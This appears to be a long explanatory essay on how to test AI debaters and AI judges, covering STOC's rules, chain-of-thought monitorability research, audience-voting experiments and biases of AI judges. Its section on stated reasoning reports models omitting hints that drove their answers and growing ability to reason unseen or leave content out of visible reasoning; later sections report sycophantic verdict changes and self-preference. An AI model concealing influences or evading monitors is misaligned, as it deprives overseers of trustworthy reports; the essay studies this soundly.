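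AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The organisers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers, and about the number of submissions. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list contains 1,665 submissions.

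STOC's new rules make named people answerable for each paper. Its call for papers says that all authors must be human and that none may appear on more than five submissions. Every submission is public, which the organisers hope will discourage rushed drafts. This also lets reviewers put a paper into a language model without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

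Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a visible author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides but not an AI presenter. The video may not correct an error or supply a missing proof. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Unlike the papers, the videos are for reviewers only.

A video is a limited test of understanding because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, and nobody interrupts with a question the script doesn't cover. It should still identify people who can't explain their paper even after a week or two of preparation. The organisers don't require reviewers to watch the videos, although the workload looks manageable. At 20 minutes each, the 1,665 videos total 555 hours, which is less than six hours for each of the 99 committee members if one person watches each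 video.

The rules also conflict. Under the policy document, reviewers judge mainly the paper, but the video instructions let them reject a paper for a poor talk alone, so a correct proof could be rejected because its presenter is a bad speaker. Authors will not hear the decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the rules work.

In a live forum, the moderator can set a harder test by asking the speaker to redo one step with a change. For example, the moderator could ask how much of the two minutes the lane would account for if the company had closed one stop instead of three. Someone who understands the argument can rework it or explain which figure is missing. A language model may do this easily, so when the debater is an AI, it is more useful to ask a few residents the question after the speech to see whether they followed the argument.

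### Did the stated reason produce the answer?

How a model arrived at a formal proof doesn't matter, since anyone can run the check again, but it does matter when listeners have to rely on the model's judgement. Suppose a model tells residents that it read all 300 survey responses about a bus lane and found the lane popular on balance. The residents can't repeat that work in an evening. If seeing the bus company's name in its instructions changed the model's answer, they would want to know.

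Many models write visible reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. A model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, including the instructions, the question and the reasoning so far. The written reasoning therefore affects the answer. But the instructions also affect it directly, through calculations inside the network that don't appear in the text, and nothing forces the model to write down every influence.

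*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes three properties of written reasoning. It is legible if a person can follow it, has good coverage if it includes every step needed to reach the answer, and is faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paper measures only legibility and coverage. A clear, complete argument that the survey shows the lane is popular could score well on both even if the model had based its answer on the sponsor's name.

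Training can make a model's reasoning less faithful. The same parts of the network often produce both the reasoning and the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding a model only for answers that look good could therefore put pressure on its reasoning too.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the visible reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length was not a sign of honesty. Both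 models are now long out of date and the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the method still works.

More recent studies have measured two abilities that would let a model's visible reasoning differ from the real cause of its answer. One is solving hard problems without writing any reasoning, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and a model that can solve a problem without written working may still use it when allowed. But readers can no longer assume that a model must have written out some of its reasoning to answer a hard question.

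The other ability is control over what the text contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at this. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content on request, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 adds that the models in these tests had explicit instructions, and that AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. A debater preparing a 150-word speech may need far less than tens of thousands of words of reasoning, so models' difficulty at that length would offer little protection.

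AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

The trend seems to be a by-product of ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines how different stages of development affect the same two abilities. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without visible reasoning, and some changes to network design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, could increase its control over what it writes, as could training on text from other models. Wang and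 colleagues call the two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through visible reasoning to become harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence for the link with text prediction and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures.

Visible reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that reading it can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than looking only at a model's actions and answers. In a forum, finding a problem in the reasoning is much more informative than finding none. If the model's reasoning includes the thought that the August figures are weak but the audience may not notice, the shopkeeper should see it, but the residents learn very little from the absence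 of such a thought.

A forum that publishes the reasoning should do so after the vote. If the audience judged the reasoning along with the speech, developers would have a motive to train models to write reasoning that wins votes, which would make it even less reliable.

### Claims that can't be formalised

Most public debates are about claims such as "the city should keep the bus lane", and a proof checker such as Lean can check only part of the case for them. Suppose an AI system argues that the lane saves 3,000 passengers two minutes each per day, or 100 hours in total. It values an hour at £10, estimates that shops lose £600 a day, and assumes that the city should keep the lane if the benefits exceed the costs. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from these premises, since £1,000 is more than £600. But the benefits exceed the costs only if an hour is worth more than £6, and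 logic alone cannot show whether it is.

#### Argument maps

An argument map is a diagram of a case, with the main claim at the top, the reasons beneath it and each objection attached to the statement it attacks. To draw one, a moderator writes down the reasons a speaker gave and then asks of each link what else would have to be true for it to hold. For the bus lane, part of the map might look like this:

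- **The city should keep the bus lane.**
  - The time saved is worth more than the trade lost.
    - The lane saves 100 hours a day.
      - Journeys are two minutes shorter than a year ago.
      - Nothing else made them shorter. *(Not stated. Objection: the company closed three stops.)*
    - An hour is worth £10.
    - The shops lose £600 a day.
  - No other arrangement would be better. *(Not stated. Objection: a lane that operated only at rush hour might save most of the time and leave room for deliveries.)*

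The model's case depends on two of these statements, which it left out. The map also shows how much of the case an objection weakens. The two statements about journey times give support only when taken together, so the closed stops undermine the figure of 100 hours even though the journey times are accurate. If the case had also included the claim that the lane makes cycling safer, that reason would be on a separate branch and the objection would not affect it.

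The shopkeeper and the model might draw different argument maps of the same speech, so each should be able to correct the moderator's version. A map can also make a weak case look strong, because ten poor reasons take up more space than one good one.

#### Questioning for consistency

A questioner can test a principle by applying it to another case. If valuing drivers' time at £10 an hour justifies the lane, does it also justify removing a pedestrian crossing that delays 4,000 drivers by two minutes a day? Removing the crossing would save time worth about £1,300 a day. The model might reply that the crossing prevents injuries. That is a good answer, but it concedes that saved time is not the only thing that counts, so the shopkeeper can then ask whether the lane makes the street more dangerous.

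A simpler test is to reword the question. The moderator can ask one copy of the model whether the city should keep the lane and another whether the city should remove it. If both answer yes, the model's opinion depends on the wording. Neither copy should be told to take a side, since an assigned debater has to defend its position however the question is worded. People also deserve some leeway on consistency, since a forum should welcome a shopkeeper changing position after hearing a good argument.

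The same approach can test for hidden influences, as the hints did in 2025. The organisers could tell 100 fresh copies that the bus company is paying and another 100 that the shopkeepers' association is, then ask each copy for its opinion of the lane. If 80 copies in one group favour the lane but 45 in the other do, the sponsor affects their opinions. If none of the stated reasons mentions the sponsor, the explanations are incomplete.

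| Method | What it could show about the lane | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | At £10 an hour, the conclusion follows from the premises | Whether £10 is the right figure |
| Argument map | The case needs the lane, not the closed stops, to have saved the time | Which of them did |
| Comparison with another case | The model counts safety as well as time | How much weight safety should have |
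| Rewording the question | The model favours the lane however the question is put | Whether it is right to |
| Changing the sponsor | The sponsor's name affects the model's answer | Whether the lane is a good idea |

Once both debaters accept the map, the moderator can limit the last round to the points they still dispute. For the bus lane, those would probably be the effect of the closed stops and the value of an hour.

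## The audience as judge

Conjecture, an AI safety company, has a standing offer of public debates about the risks of AI. The company argues that debates spread the truth by filtering out weak arguments and force people to stay consistent or adjust their beliefs to new evidence. *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* adds that stating a belief in public is a small commitment, while people who talk only in private tend to shift between positions.

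One commenter on the offer disagreed, writing that public debates very rarely converge on the truth because many things "sound good in a debate" but fail under careful analysis, and because speakers feel pressure to please the audience. The commenter preferred private discussions between experts with a public summary, or joint write-ups by people who disagree. Conjecture's selection rule gives the objection some weight, because the company prioritizes opponents with more reach or prominence, and a large following is no sign that somebody argues carefully.

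Researchers can test the part of this objection that concerns listeners by asking people a question with a known answer before and after a debate. If attractive arguments persuade listeners whether or not they are true, listeners should switch from a right answer to a wrong one about as readily as the reverse. Well-known public debates instead measure the change in the audience's vote.

### Scoring by change of vote

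The Munk Debates, a series that began in Toronto in 2008, use the same scoring as IBM's 2019 match. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains support wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. This stops a side from winning just because its position was already popular.

Of the 33 Munk Debates with a result up to November 2026, 14 moved the audience by 3 points or less. A counting mistake can decide a contest that close. After a 2018 debate on populism, the organisers announced that Steve Bannon had swayed the audience, but the next day they corrected the result to no net change.

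The starting vote also limits what each side can gain, as it did when Project Debater began with 79% support. The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco* describes a debate on whether the truth will survive AI. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it will, against the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the author Nicholas Carr. At the start, 68% of the 900 people present sided with Srinivas and Li, who could therefore gain at most 32 points, while Lanier and Carr could gain up to 68.

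If each side persuaded a quarter of the people who initially disagreed with it, the optimists would gain 8 percentage points and lose 17. To break even, they would have to persuade 53% of the people who initially disagreed with them, more than twice the share the pessimists persuaded.

The pessimists won the real debate. According to The Free Press, they persuaded 23% of the audience to switch sides and changed more minds than the optimists did. But more of the audience started as optimists, so the pessimists had more people to win over. We can't tell how much this helped them without knowing how many people switched the other way. An organiser can solve this by linking each person's two votes and publishing how many people moved in each direction. If 900 people had voted, 612 would have started as optimists and 288 as pessimists, and readers could compare the share of each group that switched.

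That would make the contest fairer, but it would still measure persuasion rather than whether the motion is true. In 2013 a Munk audience moved 28 points toward the motion that men are obsolete, matching the largest change in the series. In June 2023 another audience moved 3 points away from the motion that AI research poses an existential threat.

### Debaters who know more than the judge

Early experiments that used questions with known answers gave mixed results, which Carro and colleagues summarise in their 2026 paper. In two experiments by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, debates of one or two turns did not make human judges more accurate on difficult questions about a text. The judges could skim the text within a time limit, so they knew only a little less than the debaters.

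In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judge and allowed longer debates, and judges were then more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues used a similar arrangement in 2024 with AI debaters and the verified quotations described earlier. Their human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

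In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also tested debates in which the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Judges who heard these debates did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question alone. The most likely explanation is that the debaters in the successful experiments gave the judge new facts. A judge who has never read the story learns from every accurate quotation, even a selectively chosen one, while a judge who has the same facts as the debaters can gain only from better reasoning about them.

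Many of these experiments used stories because hiding the text from the judge is an easy way to give the debaters an advantage. But few people have strong feelings about the plot of an unfamiliar science-fiction story, while public debates usually attract people who already hold a view.

### Judges with firm beliefs

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges based on their views on COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed factual claims, for example that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital, or that infected people who feel well may carry as much virus as those with symptoms.

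Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then had three rounds with either one AI adviser or two AI debaters, all copies of GPT-4o, and had to write a comment of at least 50 characters after each round. The advisers and debaters could cite web pages from a pool of both reliable sources and misinformation, but the judges could not open the pages. The judges answered again at the end.

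Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell over 448 consultancies. The published version extends the comparison to claims about climate change and reports a 4% to 10% advantage for debate over consultancy.

Debate also improved the judges' sense of how much they knew. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower is better. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies, in which they talked to a single adviser. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancies.

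The comparison with consultancy has a serious weakness. All 68 judges took part in the consultancies, but only 51 of them went on to the debates, and Rahman and colleagues picked those 51 for thoughtful engagement and well-explained reasoning. The debate judges were therefore a better group with more practice, which could account for some of debate's advantage. This matters less for the rise from 63.2% to 70.1%, because both figures come from the same judges.

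Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics. A gap this large could easily be chance (P = 0.13 in a test of whether the effect depended on prior belief), so it is only weak evidence that debate mostly helps people who are already well informed.

The transcripts partly address the commenter's objection to Conjecture's offer. Two language models checked them for persuasion techniques, and both detected debaters citing conflicting evidence on 67% of the claims, compared with 43% to 56% for advisers in consultancies. Neither group relied much on stories or emotional appeals. So these AI debaters mostly argued about evidence, but some of that evidence came from misinformation sites, and an invented statistic can sound as convincing as a real one.

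### Judges who know little about the subject

Carro and colleagues tested people on scientific and technical subjects that most of them knew little about. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten subjects, each pair with one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair in three rounds, with up to 100 words per speech. Each of the 507 participants read or took part in only one session.

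One pair concerned supersonic aircraft. Participants first said whether people have ever built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. In the debate, one side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other side gave a reply that sounds good but is wrong: "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

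In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of 92 participants rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of 80 people in consultancies fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Two other groups read a debate and answered before discussing it, and those answers provide more evidence. The table shows how many people changed their answers after the debate or consultancy, before any discussion.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
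|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 |
| Debate only | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 66 | 80 | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI systems | 105 | 53 | 57 | 18 | 14 |

More people changed their minds in the consultancies (34 of 80) than in the main debate experiment (23 of 92). But in the consultancies, nearly equal numbers switched to the right answer and to the wrong one, as we would expect if people follow an adviser who is wrong as readily as one who is right. A forum that measured success by the number of changed minds would therefore have ranked consultancy above debate.

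The 16-point rise probably exaggerates what debate can do. By bad luck, the 92 participants started below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Across all three groups that read debates, 324 people in total, accuracy rose about 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. Luck alone doesn't explain that gain, because 35% of the people who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 16% of those who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one.

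The results are uneven, though. Debate corrected 18 of the 105 people in the last group and misled 14, even though they read the same kind of debate as everyone else. In the main experiment, the difference in final scores alone, 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy, could be due to chance because the groups are so small.

Participants who began with a false belief about the general subject improved most in the main experiment, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while those with a true belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy when they split participants by belief, so their apparently opposite result isn't directly comparable with these gains. On their measure, debate's advantage in the newer experiment is about 12 points for people with a true belief and 10 for those with a false one. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that debate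 works only for the well informed, although people who began with a false belief in the newer experiment still did slightly worse than chance after the debate.

To test whether people had learned something more general, the researchers asked another 89 participants about a related point after the debate. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might be asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants answered correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on a different question before the debate. The difference is encouraging, but it too could be due to chance.

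After reading debates, people were right more often when they were confident. In a combined sample of these readers, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85, though only 27.6% of answers met that threshold. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without improving overall accuracy, so a forum should not assume that a confident audience is accurate.

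### Counting votes

A group of judges can be more accurate than its individual members. Suppose three residents each have a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, and their mistakes are independent, meaning one person's error doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time. Exactly two are right 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. A majority vote is therefore correct 64.8% of the time. This rises to 71% with seven residents and above 99% with 200.

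As with the eleven judges in the earlier example, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is usually wrong. If seven judges vote independently and each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time.

People who hear the same speeches tend to make the same mistakes, so a real audience doesn't approach 99% accuracy. Suppose 60% of claims are easy, and each resident has a 90% chance of judging one correctly. The other 40% are misleading, and each resident has only a 15% chance. Average accuracy is still 60%. A panel of seven gets nearly all the easy claims right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy is also about 60%. Two hundred residents would do no better, because extra votes help only on claims that most people were already likely to judge correctly.

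Carro and colleagues used existing debates to test majority voting. They sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read a debate on the same pair of statements, and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards.

They also tried weighted voting, where each vote counts in proportion to the voter's confidence. If two people choose one answer with confidences of 40 and 45, and a third chooses the other with a confidence of 90, the third person's answer wins by 90 to 85. Weighted voting was right in 45.8% of groups before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with human judges. Its lead over ordinary voting was only two groups out of 72, too small to show that weighting helps. In a public forum, supporters could also skew the result by claiming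 to be 100% sure.

Voting improved accuracy by about as much as expected from combining independent judgments. The 324 people who read debates were right 58.6% of the time. If the group members were equally accurate, independent panels of three would be right 62.8% of the time, and the actual groups were right 62.5% of the time. With only 72 groups, the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that most of the gain came from the debate and a few points from counting three votes instead of one.

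The makeup of the group made far more difference. After the debate, the majority was right in 83.3% of groups where most members had started with a true belief about the general subject, but in only 41.7% of groups where most had started with a false one. An audience made up mainly of shopkeepers could therefore reach a different verdict on the bus-lane debate from one made up mainly of bus passengers, even if both heard the same speeches. Organisers can reduce this problem by inviting residents at random instead of giving seats to whoever asks first.

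### Talking it over

A forum could let its audience discuss a debate before voting, as juries do, but discussion did not improve accuracy in an experiment by Carro and colleagues. The 127 participants read a debate, answered alone and then joined an online chat with a few others. A coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Eighty participants had the right answer before the chat, and 79 had it afterwards.

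The discussion led six people to switch to the right answer and seven to switch away from it. Participants' average confidence rose from 56 before they had read anything to 71 at the end. In a separate version, each person talked with two language models, one arguing for each statement. The number of right answers rose from 57 to 60 out of 105, which could easily be due to chance.

Discussion might help more when people know different things. The participants had all read the same short debate on a subject they knew little about, so they had few facts to share. At the bus-lane debate, a driver might know when the company closed the three stops, and a parent might know when the school run starts. The experiment didn't measure how much such knowledge would add. Until someone tests this, it is sensible to record individual votes before any discussion, so that the organisers can see whether talking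 helped.

### AI systems in the same seat

Both teams repeated their experiments with AI judges and got conflicting results. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, religion and COVID-19 beliefs of each human participant and told it to judge as that person. After debates, GPT-4o with these personas reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they didn't. The human participants reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona reached 69.8%.

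Simulated residents may be useful as extra judges, but they predict real residents' votes too poorly to replace a forum's audience. The AI judges with personas gave the same answer as the matching person on only 66.1% of the claims they judged after debates. Two judges who are right about 70% and 78% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on about 61%. The personas therefore captured little of what led particular people to make mistakes.

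Carro and colleagues found no general benefit from debate for AI judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All the judges in the study are now out of date, so newer models might do better.

The researchers suggest that the larger models already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from debate, while a good argument for the false statement could still mislead them. This explanation fits the earlier experiments with hidden texts. It also fits the human results, because the people knew almost nothing about the subjects and had more to learn.

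In another set of tests, the researchers told AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the general subject and to revise it only if the debate gave strong reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy barely changed overall, but it rose for copies with a true belief and fell for copies with a false one. A model told both to keep a belief and to give it up may just be struggling with its instructions, so these tests are weaker evidence about bias than the ones with people.

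Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies that did not need to agree, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed five different models, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Variety seems to help, but the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the results don't show which kind of variety mattered.

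### Paid readers and a real audience

Every human judge in these two studies was a paid volunteer who read text on a screen, and the researchers worked hard to find attentive ones. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They dropped those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed some others at random to balance the groups. The 51 debate judges in the COVID-19 study came from a selection process that began with 650 people. A theatre sells tickets to anyone, and if a quarter of its audience paid no attention and kept their original votes, a gain of 10 points would shrink to 7.5.

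Reading also makes a judge's work easier. A debate of six 100-word speeches fits on a couple of pages, and a reader who misses the date of Concorde's first passenger flight can go back to it, while a live audience hears it only once. A live audience is also exposed to the speaker's voice, fame and sense of humour, and to other people's applause. None of these experiments measured how much such things matter, and the commenter had them in mind when warning that speakers say what looks good to a public audience.

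Live audiences also have a motive to vote dishonestly. Participants in the experiments had no favourite debater and gained nothing by misreporting their first answer. If the change in votes decides the winner, a supporter can vote against their own side at the start and for it at the end. Ten people doing this in an audience of 200 would create a 5-point swing, at least as large as the swing in 16 of the 33 Munk Debates. Paying people for accurate answers would discourage this, but only for claims whose answers can be checked.

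A real audience may judge better in other ways. The experiments told participants not to look anything up, and many of the topics had no bearing on their lives. Residents who use the bus every morning care about the answer, can check the records during the break and may notice that a figure doesn't match what they have seen. They may also hold stronger beliefs than a participant judging statements about supersonic aircraft, and only the COVID-19 study gives much idea of how debate affects such beliefs.

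A forum could measure the difference. Before the bus company releases its complete records, 200 residents could watch the debate in a hall while 200 paid readers, drawn at random from the same city, read the transcript. Both groups would answer before and after watching or reading. The organisers would need to repeat the comparison over several dozen claims whose answers come out later, because a whole group can be right or wrong together on a single claim.

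## AI systems as judges

Finding 200 residents to judge several dozen debates would be hard, and a forum with thousands of debates could not find enough people. A language model can read a transcript and give a verdict in seconds. Suttle and Lillis (2026) collected 24,000 verdicts from AI judges for *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. A person who spent ten minutes on each verdict would need about two years of full-time work to produce as many.

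AI systems already help settle real disputes. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, reports that the American Arbitration Association has launched a service in which an AI system leads and a person reviews its output. Quebec courts have annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be largely drafted by AI.

### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

The forum's software puts everything the judge needs into one text, called a prompt. In the experiment by Suttle and Lillis, the prompt contained the facts of a court case, the legal question, an argument for each party and an instruction to decide as a court in the case's country would. The model wrote its reasons and put the winner's name on the last line, where a program could read it.

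For the bus-lane debate, the prompt would contain the claim, the transcript, the results of the source checks and the criteria for deciding. The criteria need care because a judge told to pick the better debater may choose the shopkeeper, while one told to decide whether journeys got shorter may choose the model.

Suttle and Lillis noticed that the winner an AI judge named on the last line occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it. The same prompt can also produce different verdicts on different runs, so a forum should run it several times. The judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* voted eight times on each answer, and the share of votes became the score.

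### Four biases and their remedies

#### Order

Suttle and Lillis tested whether the order of speakers mattered by repeating some of their trials with the parties and arguments reversed. This changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The highest rate was for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, when set to do as little reasoning as possible. Reversing the order changed more than half of its verdicts, even though it chose the party listed first 51% of the time and so showed no preference for either position overall.

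Some of the changes were probably due to chance. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had no arguments to read, it gave its less common answer to a case about 8% of the time. Two identical runs could therefore differ in up to 15% of cases, and only 11% of its verdicts changed after the swap. Chance is a poorer explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because 18% of its verdicts changed and the same calculation attributes at most 6% to chance.

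The usual remedy is to judge every debate twice, swapping the order of the two sides, and accept the verdict only if the same side wins both times. People can decide the rest. In a forum with 1,000 debates like these, they would decide about 110 with the most consistent judge and 580 with the least consistent.

#### Length

AI judges often favour longer speeches. In early versions of the experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a critic with no word limit wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

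Judges differ in how they respond to the number of separate arguments a side makes. Of the 20 judges that Suttle and Lillis tested, five clearly favoured the side that made more arguments and three favoured the side that made fewer, so a forum has to test its own judge.

#### Confident tone

Debaters trained against a weak judge learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations. Software can remove the bold type and capitals, but confident wording is harder to neutralise. A second model could rewrite both speeches in the same plain style, and the debaters could check that it had kept their points, though nobody in these experiments tried this. Telling the judge to ignore tone may also help, but some AI judges in the science-fiction debates trusted unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

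#### Its own model family

A model may also favour text written by itself or a closely related model. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. A forum therefore can't solve the problem by choosing a more capable judge. If a version of Claude is defending the bus lane, the judge should come from another company, or the forum should use a panel of models from several companies. Hiding the debaters' names is also sensible, but a judge may still favour a familiar style.

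### When the better advocate wins

A judge with none of these biases might still side with the more skilful speaker regardless of the merits. To measure this, Suttle and Lillis used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge dissented in each appeal, which suggests that competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about the answer.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates and together wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. For each trial, software picked a case at random and gave the two parties arguments by different advocates. Twenty AI judges then decided the same trials. Some of the judges were the same model with more or less reasoning.

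Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so a judge that paid no attention to the arguments would favour each about half the time. For any two advocates, the researchers defined a judge's persuadability as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. In other words, it shows how far the stronger advocate's win rate is above 50%.

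The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. These two were usually GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, so a preference for one company's models can't explain the gap.

Part of the effect may be legitimate, since a good advocate can raise a point the judge would otherwise have missed. To test this, the researchers gave one copy of an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case and had it argue against a copy without the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, but only 51% to 68% of the time. In the main experiment, giving the summary to every advocate barely narrowed the gap between strong and weak ones. Knowing the best legal points helps, but it doesn't seem to be the stronger advocate's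 main advantage.

Human experts offered little support for the AI judges' preferences. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, about 10 more than expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest. The experiment also had no human judges, so, as Suttle points out, we don't know whether human or AI judges are easier to persuade.

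#### A judge that is hard to persuade

Low persuadability isn't always a good sign. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability of all 20 judges, but it also changed 58% of its verdicts when the order changed. In another test, Suttle and Lillis had the judges decide cases without arguments and then showed them one argument for the other side. GPT-5-nano switched 82% of the time. It probably resisted the stronger advocate in the main experiment because it couldn't distinguish the stronger argument from the weaker one.

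With the higher of its two reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 11% of cases when the prompt included an argument against its original decision but not the decision itself. When the prompt also included the decision, followed by the argument as a user's reply, it switched in 55%. The researchers attribute the increase to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. A forum should therefore never let the losing debater argue with the judge after the verdict, and should send any appeal to a fresh copy of the judge that hasn't seen the first decision.

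AI judges look better on questions with a clear legal answer. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated an experiment in which judges had to decide which state's law applied to an accident. In some versions, a firm rule required the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, a looser standard emphasised where both parties lived. A GPT model reached the legally correct result every time, while human judges did so 52% of the time. Neither the model nor the human judges favoured the more sympathetic party. So an AI judge might reliably decide whether a speaker broke the forum's rules and still be easy to sway on whether the city should keep the lane.

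### When a critic helps the judge

The split court decisions had no agreed answers, so they can't show whether hearing both sides makes an AI judge more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose solutions software can check. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debates, the same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The consultancies had no critic, but the adviser could defend whatever answer it had reached and didn't have to argue for a wrong one.

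The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 score is 82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 41.

The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

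| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
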